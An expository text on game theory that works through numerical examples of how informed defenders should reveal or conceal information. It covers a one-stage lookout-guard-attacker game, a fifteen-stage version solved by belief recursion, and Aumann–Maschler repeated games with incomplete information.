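When only the guard hears the signal, greater accuracy always helps the defenders. When the attacker hears it too, the defenders lose no more at 80% accuracy than they would if he couldn't hear it, because a blanket attack is still one of his best replies after his belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The guard starts to act on the information as soon as the belief leaves 0.5, but the attacker has no reason to change his attack until it passes 0.8, so the lookout gains by signaling within this range.

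Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, studied how far this contrast extends in zero-sum games where players learn which of several groups the true state belongs to. If only one player learns this, finer groups never hurt that player. If both players learn it, they play a smaller game within the group, and the value of the whole game is a weighted sum of the values of these smaller games. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that these are the only restrictions in the two cases. Shared information can therefore help a player, hurt her, or alternate between the two as it becomes more precise. In one of their examples, with two equally likely states, a player who wants a high payoff expects 1/3 if neither player knows the state, 1/2 if only she knows it and 1/4 if both do.

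A listening teammate makes it possible to gain from an open signal but doesn't guarantee it. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where it fails. One player sees the result of a coin flip and sends a public signal. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the coin, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If both guessers believe that one side has probability m, the team wins with probability m(1 − m) under best play. This peaks at 1/4 when m = 0.5, so any informative signal lowers the team's chances. The teammate and the opponent both use the information to guess the coin, and there is no range of beliefs in which only the teammate acts on it.

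### More than two sites

Silence leads to larger losses when there are more sites. Suppose there are ten equally likely sites, one guard, and a blanket attack that covers all ten and causes the same losses as before. Without signals, the guard is in the right place only a tenth of the time, so the expected loss from a blanket attack is 19. Full disclosure still gives an expected loss of 15, which is now better than silence. The best rule is again to point to the vulnerable site 80% of the time and split the remaining 20% evenly among the other nine, which still gives an expected loss of 12.

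This is easy to solve because the sites are alike. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2014) considers the general problem, in which someone who knows the state sends one public signal to both players of a zero-sum game and wants one of them to do as well as possible. The geometry is the same as for two sites, and the sender never needs more than one signal beyond the number of states. But assuming it is hard to find a group of fully interconnected nodes hidden in a random network, Dughmi proves that no algorithm can find the best rule for all such games in polynomial time (a standard test of whether a computation stays practical as problems grow). The difficulty lies in choosing what to reveal, since a computer can quickly solve the game that follows any given signal.

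### If the team shares a secret

The cost of 12 is the lowest the lookout and the guard can guarantee if the attacker knows their strategy and they randomize independently, as Kartik and colleagues assume. The attacker can guarantee a cost of only 10, by always making a blanket attack. Because these two costs differ, the game has no value in the usual sense. If he always made a blanket attack, the lookout would point to the vulnerable site every night and the cost would be 10. The attacker would then do better to target the site she points to. She and the guard could respond by agreeing to reverse the meaning of her signals, which would work until he found out.

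A secret coin toss lets the lookout tell the guard which site is vulnerable without informing the attacker. Before the game, the lookout and the guard toss a fair coin where the attacker can't see it. She points to the vulnerable site if it lands heads and to the other site if it lands tails. The guard knows how the coin landed, so he always knows where to go. The attacker sees her point to each site half the time, whichever one is vulnerable, so his belief doesn't change. At a prior of 0.5, the defenders would lose 10 to a blanket attack and 7.5 to a targeted one, so the attacker chooses the blanket attack and they lose 10. Carminati and colleagues use the same method in their guessing game, where it raises the team's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2.

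With the secret coin, the loss at any prior is the larger of 10 and 15m, since the attacker can still target the likelier site. This is 2 less than the loss under the best open signals when m is at most 2/3. The difference then shrinks, reaching zero at m = 0.8. The team needs a new toss for each signal because an attacker who later learns which site was vulnerable can work out what the last signal meant.

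In *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025) show which shared secrets allow a public signal to reveal the state to a teammate without giving an eavesdropper any information about it. Such a signal exists if and only if, for every value of the secret, the probabilities of that value in the different states add up to at most 1. Suppose one of two sites is vulnerable and the secret is a coin flip. A fair coin meets the condition, because heads and tails each have probability 1/2 whichever site is vulnerable, so each sum is 1. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time fails, because the sum for heads is 1.2.

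The secret can also be a private tip about which site is vulnerable, rather than a coin. Say the guard's tip is correct 70% of the time, whichever site is vulnerable, and the lookout knows what the tip was. A tip of "left" then has probability 0.7 when the left site is vulnerable and 0.3 when the right one is, which add up to 1. If the lookout publicly announces whether the tip is correct, the guard knows the vulnerable site for certain. The attacker, who doesn't know the tip, hears "correct" 70% of the time in both states and so learns nothing about which site is vulnerable.

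This standard is stricter than the lookout needs. If she and the guard use the 60% coin at a prior of 0.5, the attacker's belief moves to 0.6 or 0.4. A targeted attack would then cause a loss of 9, less than the 10 from a blanket attack, so the leak does no harm. Any coin that lands on its more likely side with probability at most 2/3 works equally well.

Teams in the field are more likely to rely on encrypted radio. *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* (Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2022) models two teammates who decide at each stage whether to share what they know, with a penalty for communicating, while an adversary listens. The adversary may hear everything, none of the content, or a noisy version. Even when the encryption is perfect, he sees whether they communicated. A lookout who used the radio only when the left site was vulnerable would therefore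 reveal the vulnerability even if the adversary couldn't decrypt the message.

When encryption is imperfect, the lookout must again choose between full and partial disclosure. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the attacker cracks a fraction e of her messages and learns nothing from the others. If she always names the vulnerable site, the defenders lose 15 when he cracks the message and 10 when he doesn't, or 10 + 5e on average. If she names it correctly only 80% of the time, they lose 12 whether he cracks it or not. She should tell the guard everything if the attacker cracks fewer than 40% of her messages. Above 40%, she should name the site correctly only 80% of the time, as she would if he were certain to read every message.

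## The same game over fifteen stages

The full model of Kartik and colleagues has fifteen stages. At each stage, the lookout signals, the guard picks a site and the attacker picks an attack, all at the same moment. The guard and the attacker see the signal only when the next stage begins, so it helps the defenders only if the same site is still vulnerable then.

### What happens between stages

Each attack does the same damage as before, but the attacker is now either active or passive, and he does no damage while passive. His action at each stage determines how the next one begins.

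| This stage | Next stage |
|---|---|
| Targeted attack on the vulnerable site | Attacker active, vulnerable site redrawn at 50/50 |
| Targeted attack on the other site | Attacker passive |
| Blanket attack | 70%: attacker active, same site vulnerable; 30%: attacker passive |
| Attacker passive | 30%: attacker active, vulnerable site redrawn at 50/50; 70%: still passive |

A failed targeted attack puts the attacker out of action for more than three stages on average. A successful one keeps him active but makes his knowledge useless, because either site may now be the vulnerable one. His old belief can carry over to the next stage only after a blanket attack.

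The lookout always knows which site is vulnerable. Everyone sees all past actions and whether the attacker is active. The players don't observe costs, so neither the guard nor the attacker can infer the vulnerable site from the damage done by a blanket attack.

Later costs count for less because the discount factor is 0.9. A cost of 10 at the next stage counts as 9 today, and one at the stage after that counts as 8.1. A steady cost of 1 per stage would add up to about 7.9 over the fifteen stages.

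### From histories to beliefs

A player's strategy could depend on everything she has seen since the first stage, and the number of possible histories soon becomes enormous. Kartik and colleagues replace the history with a belief and then work backward from the last stage.

The belief is the common information belief, which in general covers the state and all the players' private information. In this game the only private information is the lookout's knowledge of which site is vulnerable, so the belief is again a single probability, that the left site is vulnerable, together with whether the attacker is active or passive, which is public.

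Suppose each team has a coordinator who sees only what everyone sees. The defenders' coordinator can't tell the lookout which way to point, because he doesn't know which site is vulnerable, but he can give her a rule such as "point left with probability 0.87 if the left site is vulnerable, and with probability 0.50 if the right one is". Kartik and colleagues call a rule like this, which maps private knowledge to action probabilities, a *prescription*. The guard and the attacker have no private knowledge, so their prescriptions just give a probability for each action. The coordinators turn a contest between teams into a game between two players with the same information. Luca Carminati's doctoral thesis on games between teams also uses coordinators, and its common thread is the conflict between informing teammates and exposing oneself to opponents.

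The prescription then determines how the belief changes. Suppose the belief is 0.6, the lookout follows the rule above, and the attacker makes a blanket attack and stays active. If she pointed left, the new belief is

(0.6 × 0.87) / (0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.50) ≈ 0.72.

If she pointed right, it is about 0.28. After a successful targeted attack, the belief returns to 0.5 whichever way she pointed.

The last step is a recursion. At the final stage nothing follows, so the cost at each belief is the one-stage cost without a signal. One stage earlier, the attacker responds to each pair of prescriptions for the lookout and the guard with the attack that maximizes current damage plus discounted future cost, where the future cost comes from the final-stage results. The defenders choose the pair that minimizes this maximum. Repeating this at every belief gives the costs with two stages left, which are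 used to calculate the costs with three left, and so on back to the first stage.

An earlier version of the method could not handle signaling. In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012), Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues saw that backward calculation breaks down when beliefs about the state depend on the players' past strategies, so they assumed no such dependence. This assumption holds, for example, when all players share their observations and actions after a delay of one step. But it excludes a lookout whose pointing means different things under different rules. Kartik and colleagues drop the assumption and make the prescriptions part of the belief update.

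### Why the attacker's strategy drops out

In general, the recursion gives only bounds, because the coordinators in the imagined game see each other's past prescriptions and real teams do not. Kartik and colleagues distinguish two costs in the original game. The *min-max* cost is the lowest that the defenders can guarantee if the attacker replies as well as possible to their strategy, and the *max-min* cost is the highest that the attacker can guarantee if the defenders reply as well as possible to his strategy. The two corresponding values of the coordinators' game lie between these costs. If the original game has a team equilibrium, in which neither team can gain by changing its strategy alone, all four numbers are equal.

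The result is stronger when only the defenders control the common information belief, as they do here. The attacker has no private information, so his prescription is a probability distribution over attacks, and everyone sees which attack he makes. Once they have seen it, they can learn nothing more about the vulnerable site from the probabilities. His attack can still change the belief, and a successful targeted attack resets it to 0.5, but the defenders can calculate the new belief without knowing his strategy.

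This matters because players can't use a strategy based on the belief unless they can compute the belief. If the attacker had private information and used it, what his actions revealed would depend on his prescription. The defenders never see that prescription, and if they guessed it wrong, they would apply their strategy to the wrong belief. When he has no private information, Kartik and colleagues prove that the recursion gives the exact min-max cost and a strategy that achieves it. To follow that strategy, the lookout needs only the current belief and her own knowledge, and the guard needs only the belief.

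In their later model of teammates who choose when to communicate, Kartik and colleagues assume that both teammates know everything the adversary knows. Each teammate needs only her current local state and the information the team shares, so she can ignore the rest of her past.

### Two stages by hand

Let m again be the probability that the likelier site is the vulnerable one. With two stages left, suppose the attacker targets that site. He does damage of 15m on average. If he hits, he is active at the final stage with the belief back at 0.5, where the cost is 15. If he misses, he is passive and the final stage costs nothing. His total is

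15m + 0.9 × 15m = 28.5m.

If he makes a blanket attack instead, the expected damage is 20 − 10m, and he is still active at the final stage 70% of the time. The belief then depends on the lookout's signal. From the previous section, the lowest final-stage cost is 12, at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, and the lookout can split any belief in between into those two. The total is

20 − 10m + 0.9 × 0.7 × 12 = 27.56 − 10m.

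The totals are equal at m ≈ 0.72, so at a belief of 0.5 the attacker makes a blanket attack, and the total loss over the two stages is 22.56. If the lookout had stayed silent, the final-stage loss would have been 15 whenever the attacker was still active, and the total would have been 24.45, the same as under full disclosure. The signal reduces the final-stage loss by 3, as in the one-stage game, but it reduces the total by only 1.89 because the reduction comes later and only 70% of the time.

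With more stages left, a passive attacker is no longer harmless, because he may come back. Let V be the cost from the next stage onward if he is active and the belief is 0.5, P the cost if he is passive, and E the average cost if he is active and the belief is wherever the lookout's signal has put it. The two totals become

targeted: 15m + 0.9 × [m × V + (1 − m) × P]

blanket: 20 − 10m + 0.9 × [0.7 × E + 0.3 × P].

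The signal affects only E, which appears only in the second line. Repeating the calculation with these formulas, using the costs and transition rules above, gives the following costs.

| Stages left | Cost at a belief of 0.5 | Lowest cost at any belief | Attacker targets a site above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 26.8 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 36.5 | 0.73 |
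| 10 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 0.72 |

### What the full game costs

Kartik and colleagues used a neural network to compute a cost of 65.2 for the fifteen-stage game when the attacker starts active and the belief is 0.5. Their figure is within 1% of the 64.7 in the table. After allowing for discounting, it amounts to about 8.2 per stage, well below the 12 of the one-stage game, mainly because the attacker is passive in so many stages.

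The attacker makes a targeted attack when his belief is below 0.28 or above 0.72, and a blanket attack in between. Both thresholds match the hand calculation.

The defender loses much more from bad signaling in the longer game. The next table compares four rules for the lookout, starting from a belief of 0.5. In each case the guard stands at the likelier site, and the attacker knows the rule and responds as well as he can.

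| Lookout's rule at a belief of 0.5 | Cost over fifteen stages |
|---|---|
| Silence | 71.3 |
| Correct 80% of the time (best for one stage) | 69.4 |
| Best rule, correct about 72% of the time | 64.7 |
| Always correct | 84.2 |

In the one-stage game, the defender loses the same amount with silence as with full disclosure. Over fifteen stages, full disclosure is far worse, because an attacker who knows the vulnerable site is certain to hit it, does 15 damage and stays active. Similarly, the old 80% rule loses most of the benefit of signaling because it raises the attacker's belief above 0.72, where a targeted attack is now the attacker's best choice.

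### Where the lookout should signal

Kartik and colleagues describe three kinds of signaling, depending on the attacker's belief. The lookout signals substantially when the belief is around 0.5 and hardly at all when it is close to 0.28 or 0.72. If the belief is below 0.28 or above 0.72, her signals can be arbitrary.

When the attacker's belief is near 0.5, the guard is often at the wrong site and the attacker is planning a blanket attack. The lookout therefore signals in a way that moves the belief to either about 0.28 or about 0.72, the lowest points of the cost curve.

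As the belief approaches one of these points, the lookout has less room to signal. By the hand calculation, at a belief of 0.5 she points left 45 percentage points more often when the left site is vulnerable than when the right one is. The gap falls to 38 percentage points at a belief of 0.6 and 11 at 0.7, and at 0.72 she is silent. If she signaled as strongly at 0.72 as at 0.5, one of her signals would push the belief well past 0.72 and prompt a targeted attack.

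So she signals in short bursts. When the attacker returns from a passive spell, the belief is 0.5, and she signals once. At the next stage the belief is about 0.28 or 0.72, and she guards the site more likely to be vulnerable. While the attacker keeps making blanket attacks, she barely signals and the belief hardly changes. She signals again only after a targeted attack or a passive spell has led to a new draw of the vulnerable site.

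Beyond the thresholds, the attacker targets the likelier site at once, and the signal comes too late to be useful. If he hits, chance picks the vulnerable site again before anyone can use the signal. If he misses, he goes passive, and chance picks the site again when he returns. In the one-stage version, by contrast, everyone heard the signal before the attack, so a revealing signal from a prior of 0.9 could still raise the cost.

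Close to the thresholds, the lookout's signal is not completely arbitrary. It is irrelevant only if the attacker makes a targeted attack, and he knows her rule when he chooses. Suppose the belief is 0.75 and she always points to the vulnerable site. He could make a blanket attack, wait for her to reveal the site, and then hit it. From the first stage, the defenders would lose about 68 under that plan, compared with 63 from an immediate targeted attack. The formulas above imply that full disclosure is harmless at the first stage only when the belief is above about 0.86 or below about 0.14. For beliefs between these values and the thresholds, the lookout can use any rule that doesn't make waiting worthwhile for the attacker.

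*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) finds a similar pattern for a single informed player whose secret changes randomly. She reveals nothing when her opponent's belief is in certain intervals and some information when it is in others. She reveals information to move the belief away from values where silence would give her a low payoff, much as the lookout avoids beliefs near 0.5.

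### Why the attacker switches earlier

In the one-stage game, the attacker chooses a targeted attack only when he is at least 80% sure which site is vulnerable. Over fifteen stages, 72% is enough. The transition rules and the calculation above suggest an explanation, though this is an inference.

At a belief of 0.8, the two attacks do equal immediate damage, but a targeted attack keeps the attacker active 80% of the time and a blanket attack only 70%. A successful targeted attack also resets the belief to 0.5. Neither the attacker nor the guard then knows which site is vulnerable, and the defenders' losses are high in the middle of the belief range. After a blanket attack, the belief is still at one of the points where their losses are low.

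The attacker will accept less damage now to gain these advantages. At a belief of 0.72, with fifteen stages to go, a targeted attack does about 1.9 less immediate damage than a blanket attack and makes up the difference later. Roughly three-quarters of the later gain comes from resetting the belief, and the rest from staying active slightly more often.

One further stage is enough to lower the threshold. It falls from 0.80 with one stage left to 0.72 with two, and stays between 0.72 and 0.74 with more. A lookout who doesn't know exactly how long the game will last can therefore aim for about the same accuracy, unless she thinks this signal is the last that anyone will use.

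### When the truth contradicts the belief

Suppose the common belief is 0.6 that the left site is vulnerable, and the guard stands there. If the left site is vulnerable, he is already guarding it, and telling him so only helps the attacker. If the right site is vulnerable, a blanket attack does 20 damage instead of 10, and there is a 70% chance that the attacker can exploit the same mistake at the next stage. Kartik and colleagues use a belief of 0.6 to argue that the lookout should signal more strongly in the second case, when the truth contradicts what the others believe.

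Under the best split, she points left on 72% of all nights at this belief. The rate is 87% when the left site is vulnerable, which is the expected case, and 50% when the right one is. What she knows therefore changes how often she points left by 15 percentage points in the expected case and by 22 in the unexpected one. As in the one-stage game, the unexpected signal also moves the belief further and is the only one that makes the guard change sites.

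The paper's discussion of the example swaps the labels of the two sites relative to its own definitions. This doesn't affect the results, because the two sites have the same costs and transition rules.

### Why a defender on her own has a convex cost curve

In the team game, the defenders' expected cost is not convex in the belief, even when the lookout signals as well as possible. With fifteen stages left, the cost is 71.8 at beliefs of 0 and 1, 62.4 at 0.28 and 0.72, and 64.7 at 0.5. The curve is again a W, with its middle above the line between the two low points. A defender could normally remove such a hump by splitting the belief. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) proves that this happens when a single, fully informed defender faces an attacker who knows nothing she doesn't.

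In the last stage, for example, if the lookout could guard the sites herself, she would always stand at the vulnerable one. The attacker chooses at the same time, so her position can't help him, and her loss is the larger of 10 and 15m, as it was for the team with a secret coin. Plotted against the belief, this loss is a convex curve that falls from 15 to 10, stays at 10 between 1/3 and 2/3, and rises back to 15. For the lookout and the guard, the curve is a W that peaks at 15 in the middle.

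The general argument uses a coin that only the defender can see. Suppose she has a best strategy for each of any two beliefs. At a prior between them, she can toss a coin whose odds depend on the true state, chosen so that anyone who saw the result would move to the first belief after heads and to the second after tails. She then plays the strategy for the belief that matches the result. If the attacker saw the coin, her expected cost would be at most the weighted average of the costs at the two beliefs, which is the height of the chord. He doesn't see it, and having less information can't help him. Her cost at the prior is therefore at most the height of the chord, and since this works for any two beliefs, the curve is convex.

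The lookout can toss the same kind of coin, but the guard has to play his part in the strategy for heads or for tails without knowing the result. He can't toss a matching coin himself, because its odds depend on the site, which only the lookout knows. She can tell him only by signaling, and the signal reaches him and the attacker at the same time, one stage later. At the current stage, the guard has to choose a site with a belief of 0.5, so he is wrong half the time. If everyone could see her signal before the first attack, she would split the belief at once and the expected cost would be 62.4, about 2.2 lower than with the delay.

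The coin argument also applies to payoffs. Because the informed player can split the prior, the most she can guarantee is a concave function of it. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) uses this argument in one half of a longer proof. She can guarantee the payoff from silence by never using her information, so this concave function is at least as high as the concavification of that payoff. The other half of the proof shows that the uninformed player can keep her from getting more than the concavification.

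Convexity also makes a game much easier to solve. For a single defender, Kartik and Nayyar show that each step of the recursion is a convex optimization problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Their game also has an equilibrium, and the recursion gives the defender's equilibrium strategy. Neither result is guaranteed for a team whose members have different information.

### Limits of the computation

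The belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so a computer can't run the recursion at every belief. Kartik and colleagues instead approximate the cost at each stage with a neural network that takes the belief as its input, and use that network to calculate costs at the stage before. The attacker's best reply is easy to find because he has only a few attacks to compare. The defenders' best prescriptions are harder to find because the minimization is not convex, so a search may settle on prescriptions that small changes can't improve, even though very different ones would be better. Kartik and colleagues start the search from several points to reduce this risk, but they can't eliminate it.

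They make no claim about how close the approximation comes to the true cost. Errors can also build up, since each stage's network learns from the results of the next stage's network. The agreement between 65.2 and 64.7 is reassuring, but this example has only one uncertain number. In a game with many sites, or with several teammates who each know something different, the belief has many more dimensions and the result can no longer be checked by hand.

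The defenders' strategy guarantees them a cost of about 65 against an attacker who knows it. Even with perfect computation, though, it need not be part of an equilibrium, because a team equilibrium may not exist when teammates randomize independently. The attacker's best reply to the strategy is not his max-min strategy, as Kartik and colleagues point out, so he could not rely on it if the defenders could adapt to him.

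As in the one-stage game, if the attacker commits to blanket attacks whenever he is active, the lookout should point to the vulnerable site every time. The guard then has to guess only at the first stage after each new draw, and the expected loss is about 56.7. The attacker can therefore guarantee a loss of at least 56.7, while the defenders can guarantee only that it won't exceed 64.7. Where the loss falls between these figures depends on which side can predict the other. A lookout who is confident that her opponent will never switch to targeted attacks should signal far more than under the min-max strategy.

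## Secrets that are revealed by being used

When the lookout pointed at a site, she affected only what the guard and the attacker believed. A defender who works alone often has no signal separate from her actions. Like the guard who stood at one door all night, she can benefit from a secret only by acting on it where the attacker can see.

The basic theory of this problem came out of Cold War arms control. According to MIT Press's summary of the collected reports, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned research on gradual disarmament, in which each side was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology and so could not tell what an agreement was worth to it. Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn brought together a group of theorists that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Richard Stearns. Aumann and Maschler, partly with Stearns, set out the theory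 in reports dated 1966 to 1968. Researchers quoted these reports for decades although copies were very hard to get. MIT Press published them in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, chance picks the state once, and only the defender learns it. The two sides then play the same game repeatedly. At each stage they choose their actions simultaneously, then see each other's choices. The attacker doesn't see the payoffs, which could quickly reveal the state. Amounts in this section are payoffs to the defender, who tries to maximize her average payoff over a long run of stages.

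### Three games with different answers

Renault presents three standard examples, each with two equally likely states. They are bare matrices, but stories about a network fit them.

In the first game, only one of two radio channels works, and the defender knows which. She sends each message over one channel while the attacker jams one. He sees which channel she uses but not whether the message arrives. Her payoff is 1 for each message that arrives.

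| Working channel | Defender uses | Attacker jams 2 | Attacker jams 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the defender always uses the working channel, the attacker has to guess the first time, so her first message arrives with probability one half. After that he jams the channel he saw her use, and no more messages arrive. If she instead ignores what she knows and tosses a coin before each message, she picks the working channel half the time and he leaves it open half the time, so a quarter of her messages arrive for as long as the game lasts. Over 100 messages, she can expect 25 to arrive, compared with 0.5 if she always uses the working channel. When the attacker believes with probability p that channel 1 works, revealing nothing is worth p(1 − p) per message. This function is concave, so she cannot do better by splitting the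 attacker's beliefs with a signal.

In the second game, both channels work but the attacker can tap one of them. The defender loses 1 if she uses that channel while he is listening to it.

| Safe channel | Defender uses | Attacker listens to 1 | Attacker listens to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The defender should use the safe channel every time. The attacker soon learns which channel is safe, but he can't use this, and she gets 0, the best possible result. If she ignored her secret, she would lose a quarter of a point per message.

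The third game lies between these extremes. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) credits it to Shmuel Zamir. One of two servers is vulnerable. Each day the defender sends a repair crew to one server, and the attacker raids a server or stays away. If he raids the secure server, he walks into a trap and the defender gains 4. If he raids the vulnerable one, she gains nothing. The crew's location affects the payoff only if he stays away. She then gains 2 if the crew is at the vulnerable server and loses 2 if it is disrupting the secure one.

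| Vulnerable server | Crew works on | Attacker raids 2 | Attacker raids 1 | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the defender ignores her secret, the crew is at the right server half the time. The attacker stays away, and her average payoff is 0. If she always sends the crew to the vulnerable server, he raids that server and she again gets 0.

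She does better by choosing a server once, at the start, with a 3/4 chance of picking the vulnerable one, and sending the crew there every day. The attacker then believes there is a 3/4 chance that the crew's server is vulnerable. On average, she gets 1/4 × 4 = 1 if he raids it, 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 if he stays away, and 3 if he raids the other server. So she can count on an average of 1 per day. The attacker learns nothing after the first day, because the crew returns to the same server whichever one is vulnerable.

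It matters that the defender makes this choice only once, because if she drew again every morning with the same odds, the attacker could infer which server is vulnerable by counting the days the crew spent at each. If the crew had spent seven of the first ten days at server 1, for example, the odds that server 1 is the vulnerable one would be 3⁷ to 3³, or 81 to 1, and he would raid it.

If the attacker assigns probability m to the likelier server, the defender's payoff from silence is the smaller of 4(1 − m) and 4m − 2. Plotted against the attacker's belief in one given server, this payoff is M-shaped, with peaks of 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. When the prior lies between the peaks, she should send a signal that moves the attacker's belief to one peak or the other. At a prior of 0.6, this raises her payoff from 0.4 to 1. At a prior of 0.9, silence also gives her 0.4, but no signal can improve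 on it.

### The theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that the same construction works for every game of this kind. If the defender ignores her secret, both sides are in effect playing the average of the matrices, weighted by the belief. The value of this average game as a function of the belief is a curve, and the long-run value of the real game is the concavification of that curve, evaluated at the prior. Both players also have strategies that come close to achieving this value in every sufficiently long game, so they don't need to know exactly when the game will end.

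The previous section gave half of the proof by showing that the defender can guarantee this much if she splits the attacker's belief once and then ignores her secret, as in the repair game.

The other half shows that she can't get more. In a game of fixed length, the minimax theorem lets us assume that the attacker knows her strategy. He can then update his belief after every stage and play his best strategy for the average game at that belief. If her action at some stage doesn't depend on the state, she gets at most the height of the curve there. To get more, she has to act differently in different states, which moves his belief. Renault shows that the average difference between her behavior in the true state and her behavior averaged over the states equals the average distance the belief moves. Her extra gain at that stage is therefore at most this distance times M, the largest absolute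 payoff in the matrices.

The defender can't keep moving the attacker's belief by large amounts. Since each new belief equals the old one on average, the expected squares of all the moves add up to the expected squared distance between the first belief and the last. With two states and a prior of p, this total can't exceed p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at a prior of 1/2. A move of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so she can make at most 25 moves of that size or larger on average, however long the game lasts. In almost all stages of a long game, her actions therefore reveal almost nothing.

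### How fast the advantage disappears

Small moves use up less of the total for the distance they cover, so the defender can prolong her advantage by revealing her secret slowly. If she spreads the moves evenly over T stages from a prior of 1/2, each can be at most 1/(2√T) on average. That is 0.05 in a game of 100 stages and 0.005 in one of 10,000. Adding up the movement in the probabilities of both states doubles these figures. The resulting limit on her average payoff is

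long-run value + M/√T.

In the repair game, where M is 4, she can't average more than 1.4 over 100 days or 1.04 over 10,000. In many games the advantage shrinks faster than 1/√T, but Zamir found one in which it shrinks at that rate.

With more states, the attacker has more to learn and the defender can keep her advantage for longer. An older bound on this advantage multiplied M/√T by √(d − 1), where d is the number of states. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, replaced this factor with √(2 ln d), which is smaller when there are four or more states. With 1,000 states, the old bound guarantees that the advantage is below a tenth of M only after about 100,000 stages, and the new one after about 1,400. The proof measures the attacker's uncertainty by its entropy, which is at most ln d at the start. The entropy falls as the defender's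 actions reveal information, and it can't fall below zero.

These bounds assume that the attacker sees the defender's actions. If he sees only some trace of them, she may be able to use her secret without revealing it. A version of the theorem still holds, but the curve must come from a game in which she may use her secret only in ways that reveal nothing. Sorin reports that her advantage can then last longer, shrinking in the worst case like ln(T)/T^(1/3).

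### An attacker who does not know her strategy

An attacker who doesn't know the defender's signaling rule can't update his belief correctly, but he can still limit her to the long-run value by tracking payoffs.

In the repair game, the attacker sees where the crew goes and knows his own actions. He can therefore calculate what the defender's average payoff so far would be if server 1 were vulnerable, and what it would be if server 2 were. At a prior of 1/2, he aims to keep each average from staying above 1. If he succeeds, she can't average more than 1 whichever server is vulnerable.

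Suppose the two averages are 1.3 and 1.1. They exceed the target by 0.3 and 0.1, so the attacker acts as though server 1 were vulnerable with probability 3/4. If only the average for server 1 is too high, he acts as though it were certainly vulnerable and raids it. If server 1 is vulnerable, the defender gets 0 that day. David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem guarantees that any remaining excess shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, whatever she does. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this rule is optimal for the uninformed player in the repeated game.

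For other priors and games, the targets come from a straight line that touches the concavification at the prior and never passes below it. The line's heights at its two ends are the targets for the two states. In the repair game with a prior of 1/2, the line is flat, so both targets are 1.

### When the game is short

In a short game, the defender can use her secret near the end, when the attacker has little time left to benefit from learning it. If she has only one message to send in the jamming game, she should use the working channel, and the message arrives half the time. With two or three messages, an optimal strategy is to choose the channel by coin toss for every message but the last, then use the working channel. Her average payoff is 0.5 with one message, 0.375 with two and 0.333 with three, and it approaches 0.25 as the game gets longer. Renault notes that adding a stage never raises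 the average value in any of these games.

*Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives a richer three-stage example. One channel has capacity 3 and the other has capacity 1. Only the network knows which is which, and the attacker initially assigns probability 1/2 to each possibility. At each stage, he can block a channel at a cost of 1 or observe at no cost. He can see which channel is in use but can't measure how much traffic it carries. The network's payoff is the traffic that gets through plus the attacker's blocking costs.

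Li and Shamma find that the network can guarantee a total of 6.57. The other rows of the table follow from the same payoffs.

| Network's plan | Guaranteed total over three stages |
|---|---|
| Use the better channel at once, then play with no secret left | 5.83 |
| Ignore the secret throughout | 6.00 |
| Ignore the secret twice, then use the better channel | 6.50 |
| Best strategy | 6.57 |

The best strategy gradually reveals which channel is better. At the first stage, the network uses the better channel with probability 0.64. The attacker's belief that channel 1 is better rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 after the network uses it once, and to about 0.84 after a second use. At the last stage, the network always uses the better channel unless it has already used it twice. In that case the attacker is likely to block that channel, so the network uses it only 40% of the time.

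The attacker's best strategy is cautious too. At first he blocks each channel half the time. After seeing the network use channel 1, he raises the probability of blocking that channel only to 0.54. If he sees it used twice in a row, he blocks it with probability 0.68 and otherwise mostly watches.

Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the game. Suppose the current message in the jamming game carries a share w of the total weight of present and future messages. If the defender uses the working channel at once, she gets w/2, since nothing gets through later. Permanent silence gives her 1/4, so immediate use is better whenever w is more than 1/2. If she is very patient, w is close to zero and the value of the discounted game approaches the long-run value.

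Li and Shamma also try discounting in the network example, giving the first of four stages 70% of the weight. The network can then guarantee about 2.24 by using the better channel at once, compared with 1.98 by revealing nothing. The 2.24 matches, to two decimals, the value they compute for the game. The network should therefore use its secret almost immediately when the first stage matters most, although it should reveal the same secret slowly over three equally important stages.

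Aumann and Maschler nevertheless recommended studying the long-run average. Players may not know how long a game will last, or may find it too much trouble to take its length into account. A strategy that does nearly as well as possible in every long game gives them a rule of thumb.

### Computing the strategies

The theorem describes the defender's best split but doesn't give a way to find it. She has to choose the posteriors and their frequencies together, and finding the height of the curve at each posterior requires solving another optimization problem. Because the combined problem is not convex, standard methods may return a poor solution.

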